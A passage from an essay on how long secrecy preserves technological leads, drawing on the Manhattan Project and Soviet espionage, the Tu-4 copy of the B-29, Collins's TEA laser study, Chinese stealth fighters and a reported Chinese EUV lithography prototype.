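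The study doesn't measure how many designs reached rivals, so it can't show whether the doctrine lengthened anyone's lead. It does suggest that an owner that keeps its engineers from leaving may delay a leak but also get less invention from them, which gives rivals time to catch up independently.

### Dividing up the secret

Owners who cannot stop people from leaving can limit what each one takes along through *compartmentalization*, which means giving each person only the part of the secret that their job requires. One team might make a battery's electrolyte and another its electrodes, while only a few managers know how the parts fit together. Apple similarly kept many of the software engineers developing the first iPhone from seeing the hardware. Hagen mentions Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how officials divided up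 plans so that no single leak would reveal too much.

Grimes's formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. With his highest *p*, cutting the number of people who know the whole design from 1,000 to 50 lowers the five-year risk of a leak from 66% to 6%. This assumes that the other 950 can't piece the design together and that a spy doesn't target the 50. Compartments do little to protect the existence secret, since people may guess what they are building from the equipment, the budget or their colleagues' expertise.

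Separating staff into isolated teams stops people who could help one another from talking. A project with 100 engineers has 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues. If it splits them into ten teams of ten and lets only the team leaders talk to other teams, 495 pairs can still talk. Most of the forbidden conversations would have been a waste of time, but one might have been between an engineer with a problem and another who solved it last month, and nobody can know in advance which one. Mistakes also last longer when the people who would notice them never see the work.

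This lost time shortens the lead. The battery firm's closest rival was eight months behind. If compartmentalization delayed the firm's prototype by six months and the rival kept working at the same speed, the lead would shrink to two months even without a leak. Compartmentalization makes more sense for a project that is years ahead and has reason to fear spies than for one in a close race.

### One large site or many small ones

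In a 2008 discussion about nanofactories on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, a commenter called James thought secrets were easier to keep when production was concentrated in a few large plants. Suppose a government needs a third of the country's shipbuilding capacity for a secret ship. If the country has three big yards, the managers of one yard have to keep quiet. If it has 3,000 small yards, the managers of 1,000 have to, and some yards are bound to be worse at keeping secrets than others.

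Hanson replied that anyone looking for secret ships would then have only three yards to watch, and that a bigger yard should contain more potential whistleblowers. James accepted the first point for cases where a government was watching and the ship needed only one yard, whatever its size. He rejected it for cases where the danger came from the press or insiders and the project needed a fixed share of the industry's capacity.

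They were partly arguing about different things. If every worker knows what the ship is for, and building it takes the same number of workers either way, concentrating the work in one yard doesn't reduce the number of insiders. James's argument works if only the managers need to know, because 1,000 yards would then need 1,000 managers in on the secret, while a single yard would need only its own. If each yard had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, a single yard would have a 99% chance of keeping the secret that year, but the chance that all 1,000 would keep it would be about 1 in 23,000.

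Hanson's point about outsiders still holds, because a large site is hard to hide. In 1969 DuPont was building a Texas plant that would make methanol by a secret process, and parts of the equipment were still exposed from above. A fence kept people out, so someone hired two photographers to take pictures from an aeroplane. A federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that this was an improper way to obtain a trade secret, even though flying over the plant was legal. By then the photographers had delivered the pictures to a client they refused to name.

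## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

During the Second World War, DuPont helped the American government hide plants far larger than the methanol plant it failed to hide from an aeroplane in 1969. The Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American lead was four years, one month and 13 days. That is surprisingly long given that Soviet intelligence probably had a detailed description of the bomb before Trinity.

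The underlying physics was public. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus in two, and they published the result almost at once. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction can spread through the uranium, which could generate electricity or power a bomb.

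### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and persuaded the British government to keep his patent on it secret. He was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that scientists should publish, but he agreed to follow the majority.

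By the middle of March, Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. The French published this on 16 March, while the Americans asked their journal to hold their papers. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which decides whether a chain reaction is possible, so Szilard thought there was still something to protect. Under his plan, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, as did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted the plan would work.

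Joliot refused. In the official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American physicist Henry Smyth attributed this to a single letter in an American journal. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only promoters, as far as he knew, were two refugees. If competitors published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought a bomb was many years away.

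His team's next paper, on 22 April, put the number at between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries started official research. But this might not have been delayed for very long if the Paris team had kept its results secret. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week of the news of fission.

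Szilard had more success in 1940, after Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can run in ordinary uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German physicists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water to use instead. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, which might have shown the Germans their mistake, but according to Ord, nobody who needed it seems to have noticed it.

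### What the silence gave away

By the summer of 1940 a committee of American physicists was checking every paper on fission before publication and holding back the sensitive ones. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British programme, told the story in his 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for *The New York Review of Books*. Ord says the Soviets inferred this in 1940, which seems early, since the censorship had barely begun.

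Flerov could infer that a project existed, but not whether it was succeeding. His inference also came late. A *New York Times* article had already alerted Soviet researchers in 1940, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of Holloway's book. In the autumn of 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had given Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb. The Soviet government therefore had the British findings at about the same time as most American scientists did.

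It did nothing with them for about a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Peierls thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have been enough without the spies.

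### The Manhattan Project and its spies

The American programme had spent little until that month, when General Leslie Groves took charge. Over the next three years he spent more than 100 times as much as the government had in the previous three. Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion, or about nine days of American war spending. The project employed just over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but so many quit that about half a million worked on it at some point.

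Only 4% of the money went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Most of the rest paid for the explosive material. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Because uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest, separating it took enormous plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which used 60% of the budget. Another 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, where DuPont built reactors that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb.

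Groves relied heavily on compartmentalization. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what their machines were for, and many learned it from the news about Hiroshima. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss problems across groups and hold regular meetings on the whole project. This probably helped them finish sooner, but it also meant a spy there could learn a great deal.

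Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that security officers tapped telephones and opened letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Historians now know of four. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who came with a group from Britain, Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass was a machinist. The public did not learn about the fourth, Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money, because they found appeals to the good of the world more effective.

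These were some of the most important leaks:

| Date | Source | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Cairncross | British physicists think a bomb is feasible |
| March 1943 | Possibly Fuchs | Reactors can run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for bombs |
| From November 1944 | Hall | How the plutonium bomb works, in outline |
| June 1945 | Fuchs | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
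| September 1945 | Greenglass | Details of the explosives and of the device that starts the chain reaction |

The March 1943 leak shows how much a rival can gain from very little information. Soviet physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, and had calculated correctly that it would not work without enriched uranium, which they did not have. Once they heard that the British and Americans were planning reactors with ordinary uranium, they looked for another arrangement and almost immediately thought of placing lumps of uranium at regular intervals inside the moderator, as Szilard had in 1939.

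Fuchs's information was harder to replace. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that can set off the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. To avoid this, the designers at Los Alamos had to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The Soviets had no plutonium to test and did not know about the problem until Fuchs told them.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth report

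Even with all this information, the Soviet project stayed small. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, complained to Beria about weak support in September 1944. In May 1945 the two men asked for 400 more people for his laboratory. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the whole project then had perhaps 1,000 people or fewer. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July.

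Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and left the west of the country in ruins.

The Soviet government already had much of the design, but it still reacted strongly to proof that the bomb worked. Ord compares the decision about how much to spend on a bomb to an auction in which even the losers pay. A country that spends too little loses the money and gets nothing, and before Hiroshima nobody outside the American project could be sure how much was enough. Stalin also had a political reason to hurry once he had seen what the bomb could do.

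The Americans then published a good deal themselves. Groves expected his scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned Smyth's history to define what they could discuss. It appeared on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It explained in general terms how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, but left out implosion. It would have helped most countries a great deal, but the Soviets already knew much of it and used the book mainly to check what their spies had told them.

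They did learn from it, by accident, that reactor poisoning was an important problem. In reactor poisoning, the by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can slow or stop the reaction. The first printing contained a sentence about this, which Groves's staff had meant to keep secret and removed from the next printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred the problem's importance from the deletion.

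After the war, many scientists said that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves thought a rival would still have to work out thousands of industrial tricks, and that secrecy was worth having if it delayed the rival and raised its expenses. Wellerstein sees some merit in both views. The scientists were asking whether America could keep its monopoly permanently, while Groves was asking how long it could last.

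### Four years to make a copy

The lead was 49½ months. If Fuchs delivered his description in June 1945, as Holloway writes, the leak time was about minus one month and the build time about 50½ months. Ord dates the detailed description to October, which would make the leak time three months and the build time about 46. With either date, build time accounts for all or nearly all of the lead.

Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because it was the quickest option. But Fuchs might have been wrong or lying, so Khariton's staff had to check everything he supplied. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, and they credited him with remarkable intuition. Stolen information could also mislead. Fuchs passed on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb that turned out not to work. Soviet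 officials showed it to one team but not to a second, where Andrei Sakharov came up with the design that the Soviets tested in 1953.

The Soviet project spent most of its time obtaining uranium and building plants. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. Groves had quietly secured 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's in Chicago. The first reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948, on a site that prisoners had built. By 1951 the project was using more than 600,000 people, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

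Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947. He took four years, about as long as the Manhattan Project, although he knew from the start that a bomb would work and had a description of one.

Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. On that estimate, perfect security would have extended the American lead to five or six years, even with the bombing of Hiroshima and Smyth's book public. Richard Rhodes, who wrote a history of the two programmes, favours two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. For most of those 29 months, however, they had too few people and too little uranium to do much with the knowledge. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the time saved, because Soviet scientists repeated so much of the work.

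American officials expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. In a June 1948 article, Groves wrote that the Soviets would have needed a decade even if America had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered (quoted in War on the Rocks). He relied partly on industrialists, one of whom thought it would take ten years to copy the largest plant at Oak Ridge. That estimate was more reasonable than it now sounds, since the Soviets did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1951, but by then they had already tested a plutonium bomb.

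Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Physicists such as Hans Bethe, who had met their Soviet counterparts before the war, guessed about five years. Groves knew how hard the plants had been to build and how little uranium was left for anyone else, and at one point he guessed 15 to 20 years. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down but failed to allow for Stalin, who could use forced labour and strip factories from occupied countries.

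### Three physicists at Livermore

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, started an experiment that separated designing a bomb from the rest of the work of building one. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would be militarily significant for a small country. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

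According to declassified records described by the National Security Archive (2025), they could use only published sources, plus the laboratory's help with computing and other unclassified technical work. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb partly because the simpler uranium design seemed too easy to be interesting. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design ready for a hypothetical test. It was too big for a missile but would fit in an aeroplane or a truck.

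Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that the team's design would have worked. Dobson recalled that a senior colleague told the team it would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is sceptical. Two Livermore reviewers found that the laboratory's calculations did not match some of the team's figures, and thought the team's confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Government censors have removed most of the rest of the review. Wellerstein suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, but calls this a hunch.

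The three were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, by their supervisor's estimate. Still, if the design was even roughly sound, a few good physicists could work out within three years much of what Fuchs had given the Soviets, as long as they knew that a bomb was possible and could read what scientists had published since 1945.

The physicists never had to make plutonium or cast explosives. Their report assumed a reactor and processing plants that would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium a year. The physicists also didn't have to shape or assemble the parts, which takes know-how that some scholars think a country can lose if it stops practising.

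### What the monopoly was worth

People still disagree about whether America could have done more with its four-year monopoly. Some argue that it could not, because its nuclear forces were weak. The American stockpile held 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and most were about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters.

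American officers reached a similar view in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Harmon Report* (1949). They assumed every bomber would get through, and estimated that the planned attack on 70 cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe. They still thought America should be ready to use the bombs early in a war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

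The opposing argument is that a threat can work without the power to win a war outright. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought America should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. The American government never tried anything so drastic, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. He certainly feared that America would use the bomb to dictate the peace. He tried to look as tough as possible, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin while America was still the only country with the bomb. But he also believed that the Americans did not want a war, so his confidence may have come more from his view of their intentions than from the weakness of their weapons.

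A later study by a Russian weapons laboratory gives some idea of how long America's monopoly would have had to last for it to win a war against the Soviet Union. Holloway, who had seen an account of the study, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that America could not have won in 1953, when it had about 1,000 bombs. By 1957 it had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. Those figures suggest that the monopoly would have had to last between eight and twelve years from 1945. The estimate is rough, because America built many of those weapons in response to the Soviet ones.

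American leaders also did not know how long they had. In September 1949, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953 (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). Three days later, President Truman announced that the test had already taken place. Anyone relying on that estimate to use the monopoly in its final year would have acted too late.

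### Which parts depend on uranium and plutonium

Other technologies may not take as long to build as the bomb did. A spy can copy a drawing in minutes, but a country still has to make the plutonium, and Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. If the Soviets could have turned Fuchs's description into a bomb in a month, the American lead would have been zero. Software is closer to that case, because a stolen program can run as soon as the thief has suitable computers. A stolen nanofactory that can copy itself is also closer to it, but a thief with only the design would still have to build the first one, which might take as long as building Hanford.

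The ease of spying may apply better to other technologies. Ord estimates that key ideas reached the Soviets between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and thinks that a company in peacetime would struggle to keep secrets better than Los Alamos did in wartime. He acknowledges that the Soviets had an unusual advantage because many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism. Germany and Japan, as far as anyone knows, learned almost nothing, so a secret can last much longer against one rival than against another.

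Control of a scarce material can also delay a rival that already has the design, but only while the material remains scarce. Groves, like most people, believed uranium was rare, because hardly anyone had had a reason to look for it. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany.

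## From a stolen design or captured machine to a working copy

A rival may need years to turn a stolen design for a battery or an aeroplane into a product, even though it doesn't have to find uranium. A drawing of a jet engine's turbine blade shows the blade's shape and alloy, but not how to cast the alloy without flaws or where to buy metal that is pure enough. The original maker also has years of test results. Its engineers might know, for example, that the blade is thicker at the root because an earlier one cracked, while a rival might remove the extra metal to save weight.

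A captured machine and a stolen design leave out different information. Engineers can take the machine apart, measure every piece and analyse the materials, but one specimen doesn't show how much variation the designer allowed in each part. If a shaft measures 20.03 millimetres, the designer may have wanted exactly that, or may have specified 20 and accepted anything up to 20.05. A copyist who guesses too tight a tolerance will pay for needless precision, while too loose a guess may produce engines that seize up.

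### The Soviet B-29

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed there. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews for months before letting them leave through Iran, and refused to return the aircraft, according to The National Interest's *One of America's Most Dangerous Bombers Also Flew for Russia and China*. Andrei Tupolev was already designing his own long-range bomber, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead.

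Tupolev's staff dismantled one of the three aircraft and kept the other two for reference and pilot training. They made about 105,000 drawings, and the government divided the work among some 900 factories and research institutes. Many of the parts were unlike anything Soviet industry had made before.

Even the aluminium skin was hard to copy, because American mills rolled it in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres. A sixteenth of an inch is 1.59 millimetres. If a factory can supply only 1.5 or 2 millimetre sheet, the designer has to choose between a skin 6% thinner, which may be too weak, and one 26% thicker and heavier. Tupolev's engineers had to make choices like this all over the aircraft and recalculate its strength each time. The finished bomber, the Tu-4, still weighed only about 1% more than the original.

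Soviet engineers didn't copy every part of the B-29. Their version, the Tu-4, had Soviet engines of similar power, because an engine factory could develop those from models it already made, and Soviet cannon instead of American machine guns. It also needed a Soviet radio set for identifying friendly aircraft, because a copy of the American set would have identified the bomber as friendly to American forces instead of Soviet ones.

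The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947. On 3 August three of them appeared at an air show in Moscow, where foreign guests could at first assume these were the three interned B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft, a passenger version with the same wings, flew over. The bomber entered service in 1949.

Boeing's prototype had flown in September 1942, so the American lead was about 56 months. The Soviets got their first intact B-29 after 22 of those months and needed another 34 to fly a copy, although Stalin waited almost a year before ordering one. The copy flew 23 months after his order, while Boeing had needed about 25 months from the American army's order for prototypes to its own first flight. That small difference is an unfair measure of the time Tupolev saved by having three finished examples, because Boeing had been studying similar bombers since 1938 and could buy parts from the most advanced aircraft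 industry in the world, while Tupolev's suppliers had to learn to make them. A fairer comparison would be with the time the Soviets would have needed to develop an equally good bomber of their own, which nobody knows.

By 1949 the B-29 was out of date. In 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped flying the bombers by day. Anyone who takes five years to copy a machine may end up with a good copy that no longer gives them an advantage.

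### Seven laboratories and a laser

A TEA laser is far simpler than a bomber. It passes electricity through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure to produce short, powerful pulses of infrared light. Around 1970 the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could make another in a few days. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working early in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it in January 1970. Its staff then published articles and welcomed visitors.

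In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins looked for every laboratory in Britain that was trying to build a TEA laser. He asked each one he found for the names of others and identified seven, two belonging to the government and five in universities. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

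Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. One of the Canadians told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve useful contacts that Collins traced involved somebody working temporarily in another laboratory. Two people described trying to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

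Visits often failed too, because the hosts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found it impossible to machine. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins thought the first British group could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. In another case, a laser's success turned out to depend on an electrical property of a transformer that people had thought unimportant.

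University scientists also worried that better-equipped groups would take their ideas, so some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which is effective when visitors don't know what to ask.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins admitted that he had picked a field that suited his argument, because few people had learned the relevant skills in training. Better instructions might also have helped. By the time he published, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the measurements were right.

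One of his footnotes suggests that a lack of know-how is less of an obstacle to people already doing similar work. A British and a French defence laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in developing a more advanced version of the laser, apparently through their own research.

At the other extreme, Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing know-how.

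### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

Know-how that exists only in people can disappear when they retire or die. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could therefore be "uninvented". If experienced designers trained no successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original work, even though the physics textbooks would survive.

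MacKenzie and Spinardi give more of their evidence in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, was for 43 people. The technical staff grew to about 3,000, partly because the engineering was much harder than physicists had expected. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even these left out important physics and that they still relied on judgement. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good ones. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that it couldn't be done.

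More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the plutonium bomb. The work still took five years, longer than the Manhattan Project, and the result differed from the original. According to American officials, Pakistan received a detailed and tested design from China but needed several years to master one of the bomb's main parts. Iraq spent about fifteen years and a great deal of money on foreign equipment and still had no bomb in 1991, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set it back.

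The United States later lost some of this know-how. Its weapons makers needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish old warheads, but they had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew it had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

The main objection is that a state or terrorist group might settle for a crude bomb, which would take much less know-how. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed mostly worked on compact warheads with little margin for error. Many also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much depended on experience. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos bomb designer, argued that people who got hold of plutonium could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. He later put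 his name to a more cautious assessment, which still described this as possible. The young physicists at Livermore produced a plausible design on paper without any experience of designing weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a crude bomb might be much easier to build, that future bomb-makers would know a bomb was possible, and that people in the nuclear power industry would keep some of the skills alive. They also point out that almost every country in their historical evidence had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it was designing the bomb, so the total time is a poor guide to how long the design took. The first tests by new nuclear states all seem to have worked, and three of the four countries that followed America from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than America had.

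Lost know-how would therefore probably delay a new bomb programme without preventing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped the delay would give inspectors time to detect the programme. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea, arguing that lasting disarmament would also require dismantling the institutions and material supplies that sustain a weapons programme.

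### Copying a battleship and a stealth fighter

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Gilli and Gilli think this growth in complexity has made advanced weapons harder to copy, and that this outweighs the help rivals get from global trade and hacking. Any part can interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs grows from about 125,000 with 500 parts to 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, also has 1.7 million lines of software. Stealth aircraft must be assembled precisely too, because three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high can make one visible to radar.

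In their account, a copyist first needs an industry able to use the stolen information. A spy ring in the US Navy helped the Soviet Union learn how America made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Soviets overcame this in the early 1980s by illegally buying better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine. The copyist also needs the know-how, which is now spread across too many people to obtain by recruiting a few. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, America's newer stealth fighter.

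Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit.

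China had more help when it set out to build a stealth fighter. The Gillis note in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and that Chinese and Russian experts examined an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had come down in Serbia in the 1990s. In a passage quoted in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), they add that Chinese hackers broke into American systems in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Yet the Gillis judged that China's fighter, the J-20, was still inferior to the F-22 after twenty years of work.

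In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that stolen files may be out of date or omit the procedure for making a material, and that some of the instructions may make no sense to anyone who wasn't there when the engineers chose them. He said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, but that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

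Robert Farley, an American political scientist, largely agreed about stealth aircraft but doubted that the battleship was a fair comparison. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies. Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship armed only with big guns before Britain, but built theirs more slowly. He thought precision-guided weapons were the closer modern equivalent, and China had mastered those more successfully than stealth. Many industrial countries can obtain cruise and ballistic missiles, so whether a country has them depends more on whether it wants them than on whether it can get them. He added that legal arms sales, which often include help with production, may spread technology better than hacking.

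In a reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis said they were pleased that Farley largely agreed with them. The remaining disagreement is over why China progressed more slowly. Their original article blames complexity, while Farley stresses that stealth needed new research. This is hard to settle with one ship and one aeroplane, because the aeroplane was both more complex and more novel. Germany was also one of the world's leading industrial countries in 1906, while China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet designs of aircraft.

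A rival may not need to match the best weapon, either. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits most of China's military capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, considered all of China's military capabilities, whereas Gilli and Gilli asked whether one aircraft equalled its American counterpart. The obstacles were also temporary. By 2021 China was showing J-20s with Chinese engines, and at the end of 2024 people filmed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. Gilli and Gilli make a good case that hacking did not let China catch up within a few years, but they wrote in 2019, and their evidence can't show how long the gap would last.

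### China's chipmaking machine

The most advanced computer chips depend on a machine that may be even harder to copy than a stealth fighter. It prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine detail. It makes the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it sell one to China.

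In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, as part of a government programme in which Huawei coordinated firms and research institutes. Some recruits received large signing bonuses and worked under false names. The project obtained parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each desk.

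Soviet engineers had only the aircraft itself to work from when they copied the B-29, but the Shenzhen laboratory had hired people who had worked on the original machines. Even so, its prototype had not made a working chip, though it could produce the right kind of light. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor, far more space than ASML's machine. Precise optics of the kind Zeiss makes were a major obstacle.

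The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that it then took nearly two decades and billions of euros to produce commercial chips in 2019. If China makes its first working chips in 2030, it will have needed about five years for a broadly similar stage. Some of the time saved would come from the know-how of former ASML staff, and some from knowing that the method works. A chip factory would still need a machine that runs reliably day and night, which could take much longer to achieve than a first working chip.

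### When the object can make more of itself

ASML's machine helps to make chips, but it can't make mirrors, lasers or another copy of itself. A thief who stole one would have a single machine and would soon need spare parts. If the stolen object contains everything needed to make more of it, however, the thief can copy it without drawings or an understanding of how it works.

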